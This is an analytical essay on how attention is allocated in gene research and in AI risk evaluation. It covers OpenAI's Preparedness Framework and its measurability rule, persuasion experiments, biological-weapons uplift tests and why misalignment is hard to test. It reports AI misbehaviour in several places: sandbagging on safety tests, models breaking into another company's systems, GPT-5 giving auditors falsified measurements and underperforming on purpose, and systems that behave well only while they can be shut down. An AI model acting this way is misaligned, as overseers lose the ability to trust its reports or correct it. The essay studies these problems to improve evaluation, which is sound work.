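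Working on an organism that is easy to study can lead to research on genes that nobody has studied in humans. Stoeger and colleagues list the declining share of scientists who use model organisms, a trend that sped up around 2000, as one possible reason research topics have become so fixed. Genes with no counterpart in other species do not get this benefit and remain less studied. The benefit also does little to justify another paper on a popular gene if the tools and results are useful only for that gene.

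### Making neglected genes cheaper to study

If past work makes some genes easier to study, funders could pay to make others easier to study too. The main evidence that this would redirect research comes from nuclear receptors, a family of 48 human proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Drug companies tried to find a chemical that would activate or block each one, but found one for only some of them.

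Isserlin and colleagues found that by 2009, a good chemical tool was on the market for each of the 19 most studied receptors, but for only 2 of the other 29. Papers on a receptor tended to increase when its tool became available. Before that, scientists had favoured receptors with links to disease. Ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes, had few selective chemical tools, and disease links also seemed to matter most for them.

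Isserlin and colleagues admit they cannot separate cause from correlation. Their comparison is fairer than most because the companies tried to cover the whole family instead of starting with only the popular receptors. But chemicals also existed for many of the neglected receptors, though they were either poor or not on sale. Suppliers may have marketed the good chemicals partly because scientists were already interested in the receptors they targeted.

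Isserlin and colleagues recommended making high-quality tools for all human proteins and selling them without restrictions on their use. Their co-author Aled Edwards told The Scientist that this rarely happens because scientists usually justify a project by the importance of the protein, and nobody can show that an unstudied protein is important without the tools to study it. He thought funders would have to set aside money for these tools, and that many scientists would object while other excellent projects went unfunded.

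The Illuminating the Druggable Genome project, which Phan and colleagues date to 2017, tried to do something similar for three families of proteins that drugs might be able to target, including kinases and ion channels. Phan and colleagues' measure of inequality was still high in 2022. This is disappointing, but it isn't a good test of the project, because five years is a short time for new tools to lead to published findings and the measure covers all human proteins.

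Richardson and colleagues tried a much cheaper remedy, a free program called Find My Understudied Genes. A scientist enters the genes identified in an experiment and filters them by how much others have studied them and which methods could be used to study them. An early version drew the team's attention to *Sfpq*, a gene that nobody had studied in ageing. Other scientists had shown that cells need it to make RNA from long genes, and the team found that it becomes less active as mice age. The team therefore proposed that long genes in general become less active with age. They confirmed the pattern in several species in 2022, and two other groups published the same finding within months.

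The example shows that a neglected gene can lead to a general result, but because other groups also succeeded, it is hard to know how much the program contributed. Other scientists have also used the program's data. *Underexplored Molecular Mechanisms of Toxicity* used its publication counts for 19,243 genes to class those with fewer than 200 papers as underexplored. The program makes neglected genes easier to find, but a laboratory that chooses one may still have to make its own antibodies and other tools.

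## OpenAI's rule that a tracked danger must be measurable

An AI company that ignores a danger may release a product that harms people, which is worse than missing a discovery, as a biologist may do by ignoring a gene. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published rules for choosing which dangers to test for before it releases a new model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger gets full attention only if the company can measure it.

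### The five conditions

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company makes an ability of its models a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five conditions. The risk must be plausible, with a traceable causal path from the ability to the harm, and the harm must be severe. The risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The risk must be measurable, which requires "capability evaluations that measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm".

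OpenAI accepts tests that it can "construct or adopt", so a danger can qualify before its test exists. This requirement is close to what Fischer calls feasibility. It is stricter than Popper's testability in principle, because someone must be able to build the test, but it sets no limit on cost. The company's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, set a higher bar by describing Tracked Categories as areas where OpenAI already has "mature evaluations". By that description, a danger qualifies only after people have done much of the work of learning to test for it.

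OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

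Some of these thresholds are much easier to measure than others. Testers can check whether a model can break into a well-protected computer system. But a model reaches High in AI research if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. No test score corresponds directly to that, so OpenAI has to rely partly on judgement even for a danger it classes as measurable.

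OpenAI also runs automated tests, which it describes as proxies, on every new model to decide when to run tests that take more work. If a model's scores stay below preset levels, an internal committee can conclude that it has not reached a threshold. The committee can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an investigation by outside experts. Testing in this order saves work, but its reliability depends on how often the automated tests miss a dangerous model. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and that only models with high scores get a deep dive. One dangerous model gets through if the automated tests catch 90% of them, and five get through if the tests catch half.

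### Dangers that wait for a test

OpenAI puts five other dangers in its Research Categories. Four concern what a model might do by itself: act for a long time without human direction, copy itself and acquire resources, undermine its safeguards, or sandbag, which means performing worse on safety tests than it would in real use. The fifth is help with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI says some need more research "before they can be rigorously measured", while others matter mainly because they could weaken the safeguards against tracked dangers.

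Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a danger that OpenAI moved down partly because it is hard to test. The company explains that much of the necessary expertise is secret, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also says that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. A company could reasonably give the danger less attention because these requirements make it less likely, whereas secrecy makes it harder to assess without reducing it.

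OpenAI handles sandbagging better, because here poor measurement leads to more caution. If a model may be hiding its abilities, the company proposes either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

OpenAI promises to study how each danger in its Research Categories could arise, pay for better tests and review the evidence periodically. But it does not promise to test every new model for these dangers, and most of the extra precautions it suggests would apply only to models that had already reached High or Critical in a tracked category.

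### Why a threshold needs a test

A threshold commits a company to act when a model becomes dangerous enough. If no test can detect that point, the company may never have to act, even though it seems to have dealt with the danger, and outsiders can't easily accuse it of breaking its commitment. This is the best argument for the measurability rule, and events in 2026 gave it some support.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and kept many training and testing jobs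 on hold until they met stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

A company seems very unlikely to do this over a danger it has no test for. But OpenAI tightened its controls in August, before it had settled the question. A company could likewise act on a danger with a poor test once it can no longer rule the danger out. It could not do so for every imaginable danger, because it can hardly ever rule those out and so would never release anything. With Astra, rising test scores gave OpenAI a specific reason to worry.

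OpenAI also took some precautions that summer without waiting for a score. For example, it paused part of its research immediately after learning that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November. It was still using the old levels that month, when it released another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

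Its practice had changed, though. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This could matter a great deal for dangers that are hard to test, because the lack of a good test makes it harder for the company to show that a model is safe, whereas it would help the company if evaluators had to show that the model was dangerous.

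### What the rule leaves out

The main objection to the rule is that a grave danger can go untracked because nobody has built a test for it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complains that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. He argues that a company should track and evaluate risks long before they become problems, and worries that OpenAI will put off addressing some until it is too late.

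The rule can also reinforce itself, much as past research on a gene makes the next study easier. Releases depend on the results for tracked dangers, so OpenAI has a strong reason to keep improving those tests. It has less reason to build a test for a danger that can't yet delay a release, and without a test that danger stays untracked. OpenAI's promise to invest in tests for the Research Categories is the right remedy, but the framework sets no budget or deadline.

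Making the danger measurable does not guarantee a firm response, either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on the 2025 version, found the framework clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it pointed out that the safeguards sections generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

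### Persuasion

Persuasion was the most conspicuous danger that OpenAI dropped in 2025. The company had tracked it since December 2023, when it released the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. That version defined the highest level of persuasion risk as a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

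OpenAI said that it left persuasion out because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. To address these risks, it would rely on steps such as banning the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating attempts to run influence operations. It did not say that persuasion was hard to measure. The only technical reason that *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* could find in the rules for leaving persuasion out was the condition that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

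Researchers have since measured persuasion in some detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

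To give the human persuaders a fair chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the proposals, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Proposals a week in advance | 6.9 |
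| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

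The models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

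In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to an AI model gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human conversations from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

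Researchers can measure whether AI models are persuasive, but it is much less clear whether those measurements track severe harm. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the most they could give away was £1. A 1.9-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that 1.9% of the vote would shift, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. OpenAI could therefore have argued that persuasion fails the measurability condition too, since that condition requires tests to closely track the potential for severe harm. But if OpenAI read the condition that strictly, it would also have to ask how closely its tests for the tracked dangers follow their potential for severe harm.

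The study also took seven months to run, and the tournament needed another 9,475 conversations. A company that releases models every few weeks could not repeat all this each time, but it might find a quicker proxy. One candidate is the number of factual claims, which software can count. Across 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained about 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But a model might learn to persuade in some other way, such as by flattery, which counting claims would not detect.

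Two of the six models in the study were OpenAI's, but the framework did not require the company to respond to the results. A danger can trigger action only if there is both a test for it and a threshold.

### How other rules choose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no general requirement that a danger be measurable. It sets thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems in important positions, and the automation of research. Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in advance which tests will show that a model has reached them. Instead, it recommends requiring a developer whose model reaches a threshold to make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains what the company commits to regardless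 of competitors. For sabotage, for example, it will publish details of its models' abilities and of how it monitors them.

Ease of measurement does matter for the last threshold. Rapid automated research could be dangerous in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only how well its models do AI research. One reason is that this is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Anthropic also thinks that AI research suits the current strengths of AI systems, and that faster progress there could bring on all the other threats. The other fields still fall under the threshold, so ease of measurement affects only what Anthropic tests first. Anthropic gives no date for testing the other fields.

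This approach keeps dangers on the list when nobody can test for them, but it makes the policy harder to enforce, because a company can more easily be too lenient with its own arguments than explain away a bad test score. Anthropic warns that companies may disagree about what counts as a good assessment of risk, and suggests that independent bodies should judge the arguments.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, are only partly free to choose which dangers they assess. They must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI systems; and harmful manipulation. They then normally have to divide each risk into measurable levels, but they can't drop any of the four for being hard to measure. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework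 starts from the ways a model could cause severe harm and works back to the abilities it would need. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the EU Code and a Californian law. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. But a company that follows the Code has an obligation to regulators to assess manipulation, even if its own rules leave the subject out.

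### When the hypotheses are dangers

Peirce's rule orders tests by the probability of each hypothesis divided by the resources needed to test it. This suits a search for a single answer, but several dangers may be real at once, so finding one does not end the search. Each real danger also keeps doing harm until someone finds it, so a tester should consider how much harm builds up before then.

Suppose that one team tests for two dangers, one after the other, that each test is decisive, and that the harm stops as soon as the team finds the danger. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *h* the harm it does each month if it is, and *t* the number of months its test takes. The expected harm is

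A first: p(A) · h(A) · t(A) + p(B) · h(B) · [t(A) + t(B)]

B first: p(B) · h(B) · t(B) + p(A) · h(A) · [t(A) + t(B)]

Testing A first makes B wait an extra t(A) months, which adds p(B) · h(B) · t(A) to the expected harm. Testing B first adds p(A) · h(A) · t(B). The team should therefore start with whichever danger has the higher value of

p · h / t

With more than two dangers, it should test them in descending order of this score.

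For example, suppose danger A has a probability of 0.2, would do 10 units of harm a month and takes 1 month to test. Danger B has a probability of 0.1, would do 100 units a month and takes 4 months to test. A scores 2 and B scores 2.5. If the team starts with A, the expected harm is 2 + 50, or 52. If it starts with B, the expected harm is 40 + 10, or 50. The team should test B first, even though B is half as likely and takes four times as long to test. Peirce's rule would put A first by a wide margin.

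Ease of testing still matters. If B's test took 5 months, the two dangers would tie, and if it took 6, the team should start with A. But because harm is divided by testing time, a large enough harm can outweigh a slow test.

An entry condition can exclude a danger that ranking by score would put first. Suppose there is also a danger C, with a probability of 0.1 and a harm of 1,000 units a month. Its test would take 20 months because researchers would have to invent it. C scores 5, the highest of the three. Testing C, then B, then A gives an expected harm of 2,290, while leaving C until last gives 2,550. If the company considers only dangers that it can test for within six months, it never tests for C. After five years the expected harm is 6,050 and still growing by 100 a month.

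If nobody could ever build a test for C, the score would fall towards zero as *t* grew, so a team using the formula would also spend no time on testing. This is sensible, since the time would be wasted. But C would still have an expected harm of 100 units a month, which is a reason to limit what the model can do or who can use it. Ease of testing is relevant to choosing what to test, but not to choosing what to guard against. OpenAI's Tracked Categories largely combine these two choices, because the same list determines which dangers the company tests every new model for and which ones can delay a release. The Research Categories only partly separate them.

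The calculation leaves out a good deal. If a test would catch a real danger only half the time, the team should halve the test's score. A sudden disaster does no harm in most months, but the team can multiply the harm it would do by the chance of it happening in a given month, so a 0.1% monthly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people counts as 10 deaths a month. The order of the tests also matters less if the company withholds the model until every test is finished, although the company then has a commercial reason to skip the slow ones.

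The formula gives no extra weight to harms that are instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow harm such as manipulation can rank high if it affects enough people. But OpenAI's condition has a reasonable purpose, since early testing prevents less damage from slow, reversible harms, which people may notice and correct after release.

Estimates of harm are also easiest to exaggerate when a danger can't be tested. Anyone can put the danger that worries them most at the top of the list by claiming that it would kill a billion people. OpenAI's condition that a risk be plausible helps because it makes people explain how the harm would happen. Plausibility is a better filter than measurability, since an implausible danger is probably less likely to occur, while one that is hard to measure may be just as likely as any other.

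A general measure of ability could give some weight to dangers that have no test of their own. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become before their developers have shown adequate safeguards. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), it proposed to measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is very easy to calculate. A limit based on it could make developers more cautious about a powerful model before anyone knew what it might do wrong. But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they do with tools, depending on their later training. OpenAI accepts that such scores don't guarantee control, and its first requirement for passing a limit would be that developers can monitor the model's behaviour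 well enough.

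## Biological weapons risk, measured by quizzes and by laboratory trials

Biological weapons are one of the dangers that OpenAI considers measurable, but nobody can measure the danger directly. That would mean giving people an AI model and seeing whether they could build a weapon, which no responsible evaluator would do. Evaluators instead use proxy tests, which measure something related to the danger more cheaply or safely. Many of these tests estimate *uplift*, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. By early 2026 the results seemed to conflict. AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of virology, but in the largest laboratory trial, AI had not significantly increased the number of novices who could do the work.

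### Written tests

The simplest proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. LAB-Bench, for example, contains multiple-choice questions about tasks in biology research. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model without recruiting anyone. But a model may correctly answer an expert's question and still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, comes closer to practical work, with 322 questions about problems that arise in experiments. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that tests of this kind ask people to pick out all the correct statements from a list of 4 to 10. Someone guessing at random would get a question with 4 statements right one time in 16, and one with 10 statements one time in 1,024. A score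 that would be no better than chance on an ordinary multiple-choice quiz can therefore be well above chance on these tests.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of this test in 2025. Novices with AI scored 28% in a study published in February 2026, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without any human help. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* reported in November 2026 that the company's new model, Beam, scored 52% on a text-only version of the test, compared with 21.1% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, compared with 31% for experts.

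The 28% comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave 57 novices questions from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But AI models working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

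### Plans that nobody carries out

In a planning exercise, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. This takes more work than a quiz, but it shows whether people can get useful answers from a model and combine them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The exercise involved 527 novices and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with about 140 people working on biology. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether the writer had used AI.

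The model produced no material uplift in biology, although experts rated its guidance as expert-level in 19% of cases. It produced material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model until it no longer did. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an existing one. This strict rule reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss, which is the worse mistake when the danger is this severe.

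The experts also had to guess whether each plan would work, since nobody could try it. An exercise can be so hard that it reveals little about how much the AI helps. In one that Reflection AI ran with 20 people, the median score was zero both for the group with AI and for the group without it.

### The laboratory trial

Evaluators can measure the real danger more closely by having people do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that developers use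 to block dangerous requests.

Each group had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged their results did not know which group each participant was in.

The five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so. The table shows the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial.

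| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of the differences in the core tasks or in measuring RNA was statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and 21 of those steps were each reached by a larger share of the AI group.

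Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For a novice with a 10% chance of success without AI, that would mean about a 14% chance with it, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

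### What 153 people could show

Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The tasks were much harder than any of them expected, and so few participants succeeded that only a very large effect could have been distinguished from chance.

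In the internet group, 6.6% of participants succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise completion to the 27% that forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a near doubling. A trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%.

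A few able participants also had a large influence on the result. Four people in the AI group and five in the group without AI completed all three core tasks. Nobody could start producing the virus before growing cells. If success at growing cells had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have completed all three tasks. The higher numbers suggest that the same people tended to succeed at both. If the random assignment had put two of the five in the AI group instead, and they had still succeeded, the completion rates would have been 8% with AI and 4% without.

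### Why the tests disagree

One explanation is that written tests exaggerate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, and those who used the models more were no better at growing cells. These results fit Collins's finding that laser builders could not learn their craft from written instructions.

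The other explanation is that the trial was too small and its models too old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave this view some support in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after examining the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at DNA assembly, which begins with choices that can be made entirely on a computer. The original analysis had found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials had requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. The models had often given them bad advice.

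Of the 29 people who made the right choices, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 still failed. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the wrong choices may also have been less skilled at the bench. Bad advice and lack of practical skill both seem to have held the novices back, and only the bad advice is specific to the models of 2025.

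Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. Some of the researchers work for SecureBio, which makes the Virology Capabilities Test, but anyone could check their main finding against the participants' notebooks.

The disagreement between the tests is also smaller than the figures suggest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift in written tests with uplift in laboratories. The 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' study measures accuracy on questions, while the 1.42 in the trial measures the chance of completing a practical task. Someone could get four times as many answers right and still fail a long experiment because of one mistake.

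The trial was itself a proxy test. It made success easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and separating it into tasks. But it also made success harder by giving people only 156 hours and no human help. And it studied novices, who are easier to recruit than trained biologists but may not be the people whom AI would make most dangerous. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks, describes a planning exercise for biologists with PhDs. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of this kind with experts.

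Even if AI adds little, inexperience may not be much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. Five novices in the trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, which partly supports that claim. But 71 others did not, so inexperience still stops most people, at least for a while.

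### Models change faster than trials

A trial takes so long that the models it tests are out of date by the time the results appear. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, a researcher who worked on the trial wrote that developers have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. As of November, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence on novices concerns models more than a year old.

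Finding people who could run a trial was harder than paying for one. This trial took a team of four more than a year. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are easier mainly because developers can reuse them, and that advantage shrinks if models become too capable for them within months.

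The post proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check the models released in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so one trial could cover several models. The trials would also help developers interpret benchmark scores by showing which scores correlate with success in the laboratory. The internet group's 6.6% success rate in the 2025 results should stay relevant for a long time because it does not depend on how good AI models are. It also provides evidence about what novices can do without AI, on which there had been little agreement.

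Better quick tests could help between laboratory trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work often involves failed experiments and unclear images, which older benchmarks may leave out. The new benchmark is closer to real laboratory work, but it tests AI systems working by themselves, so it cannot show whether a novice would ask them the right questions.

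### Using quizzes to rule danger out

A low score on a written test can be reassuring, though a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. A model that cannot answer questions about why experiments fail probably cannot guide a beginner through an experiment. According to METR's post, developers could rely on low scores until recently, because models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks.

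Invented numbers can show why this worked and then stopped working. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a quiz gives a high score to 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. A low score then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.7%, so the developer can save the expensive trial for models with high scores. Now suppose models improve, so that 90% of the harmless ones get high scores too. A high score then raises the chance only from 10% to 10.5%. The quiz is still cheap, but almost every model now gets a high score, from which the developer learns almost nothing.

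Even a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the best out of the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show the least a model can do, but not the most. In one test it describes, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A low score is also weak evidence about skills the quiz leaves out, such as obtaining materials or avoiding the police.

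A quiz is therefore a sound first step as long as harmless models often fail it, dangerous models rarely do, and the testers try hard to draw out what the model knows. By 2026, the leading models usually passed most biology benchmarks, so if most of these models were harmless, those benchmarks no longer met the first condition.

### Acting before the results are in

Developers who can no longer rule out the danger have mostly assumed that it may be real. In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as having reached its High level in biology, without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that May. Zhang and colleagues write that small trials with novices contributed to that decision. Hindustan Times reports that Google also took extra precautions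 in 2025, for the same reason.

OpenAI made its decision while the laboratory trial was still running with models of about the same generation. The trial later suggested that such models gave novices only modest help. That does not make the precaution a mistake, because OpenAI did not have the result in July, and even that result could not rule out that the models nearly doubled novices' success. METR's post adds that good safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that waits for trial evidence of danger may have to delay its product or release it without those safeguards.

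Safeguards added as a precaution sometimes block scientists with legitimate questions, and they may do little to stop an attacker. Nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards on the models they used. Once a company has classified a model as dangerous, it also has less reason to pay for a trial, although only a trial could show whether the restrictions are necessary.

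Releasing a model before running the trial is reasonable only if the company can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, as it can when it runs the model on its own computers. But Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so Reflection AI cannot recall the copies if a later trial finds that the model helps novices make weapons. The slow test is therefore most useful before such a model is released, although the company is least likely to have time for it then.

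## Misalignment and social harms, which are hard to test

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment is hard to test for because the system may recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. Cells in a dish, by contrast, grow the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial, so biologists can rely on a careful laboratory test even if it takes months. Social harms are hard to test for a different reason. An AI model can weaken trust in the news or change what work people can find, but only in combination with millions of users and many other systems, which evaluators cannot reproduce in a laboratory.

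### When a good result can mislead

The Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, written for general readers, compares AI safety with car safety. Engineers crash cars on purpose to learn roughly what would happen in a real collision. A fault they miss usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. The essay gives four reasons why misalignment is harder to test for.

One reason misalignment is hard to test is that if developers change how they train a system and then see less deception, the system may have become either more honest or better at not getting caught. This problem is named after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. A system might also behave well only while people can still shut it down. This problem is named after King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two daughters whose flattery stops once he has no power. The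 essay also compares today's systems to the laboratory mice used in medical research, because they may be too different from later systems to show how those will behave. Finally, nobody has experience with systems far more capable than people.

The comparison with mice is less apt than it was when the essay appeared, because some existing models already deceive people in tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements and sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities. It also reports that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than an earlier model, o3.

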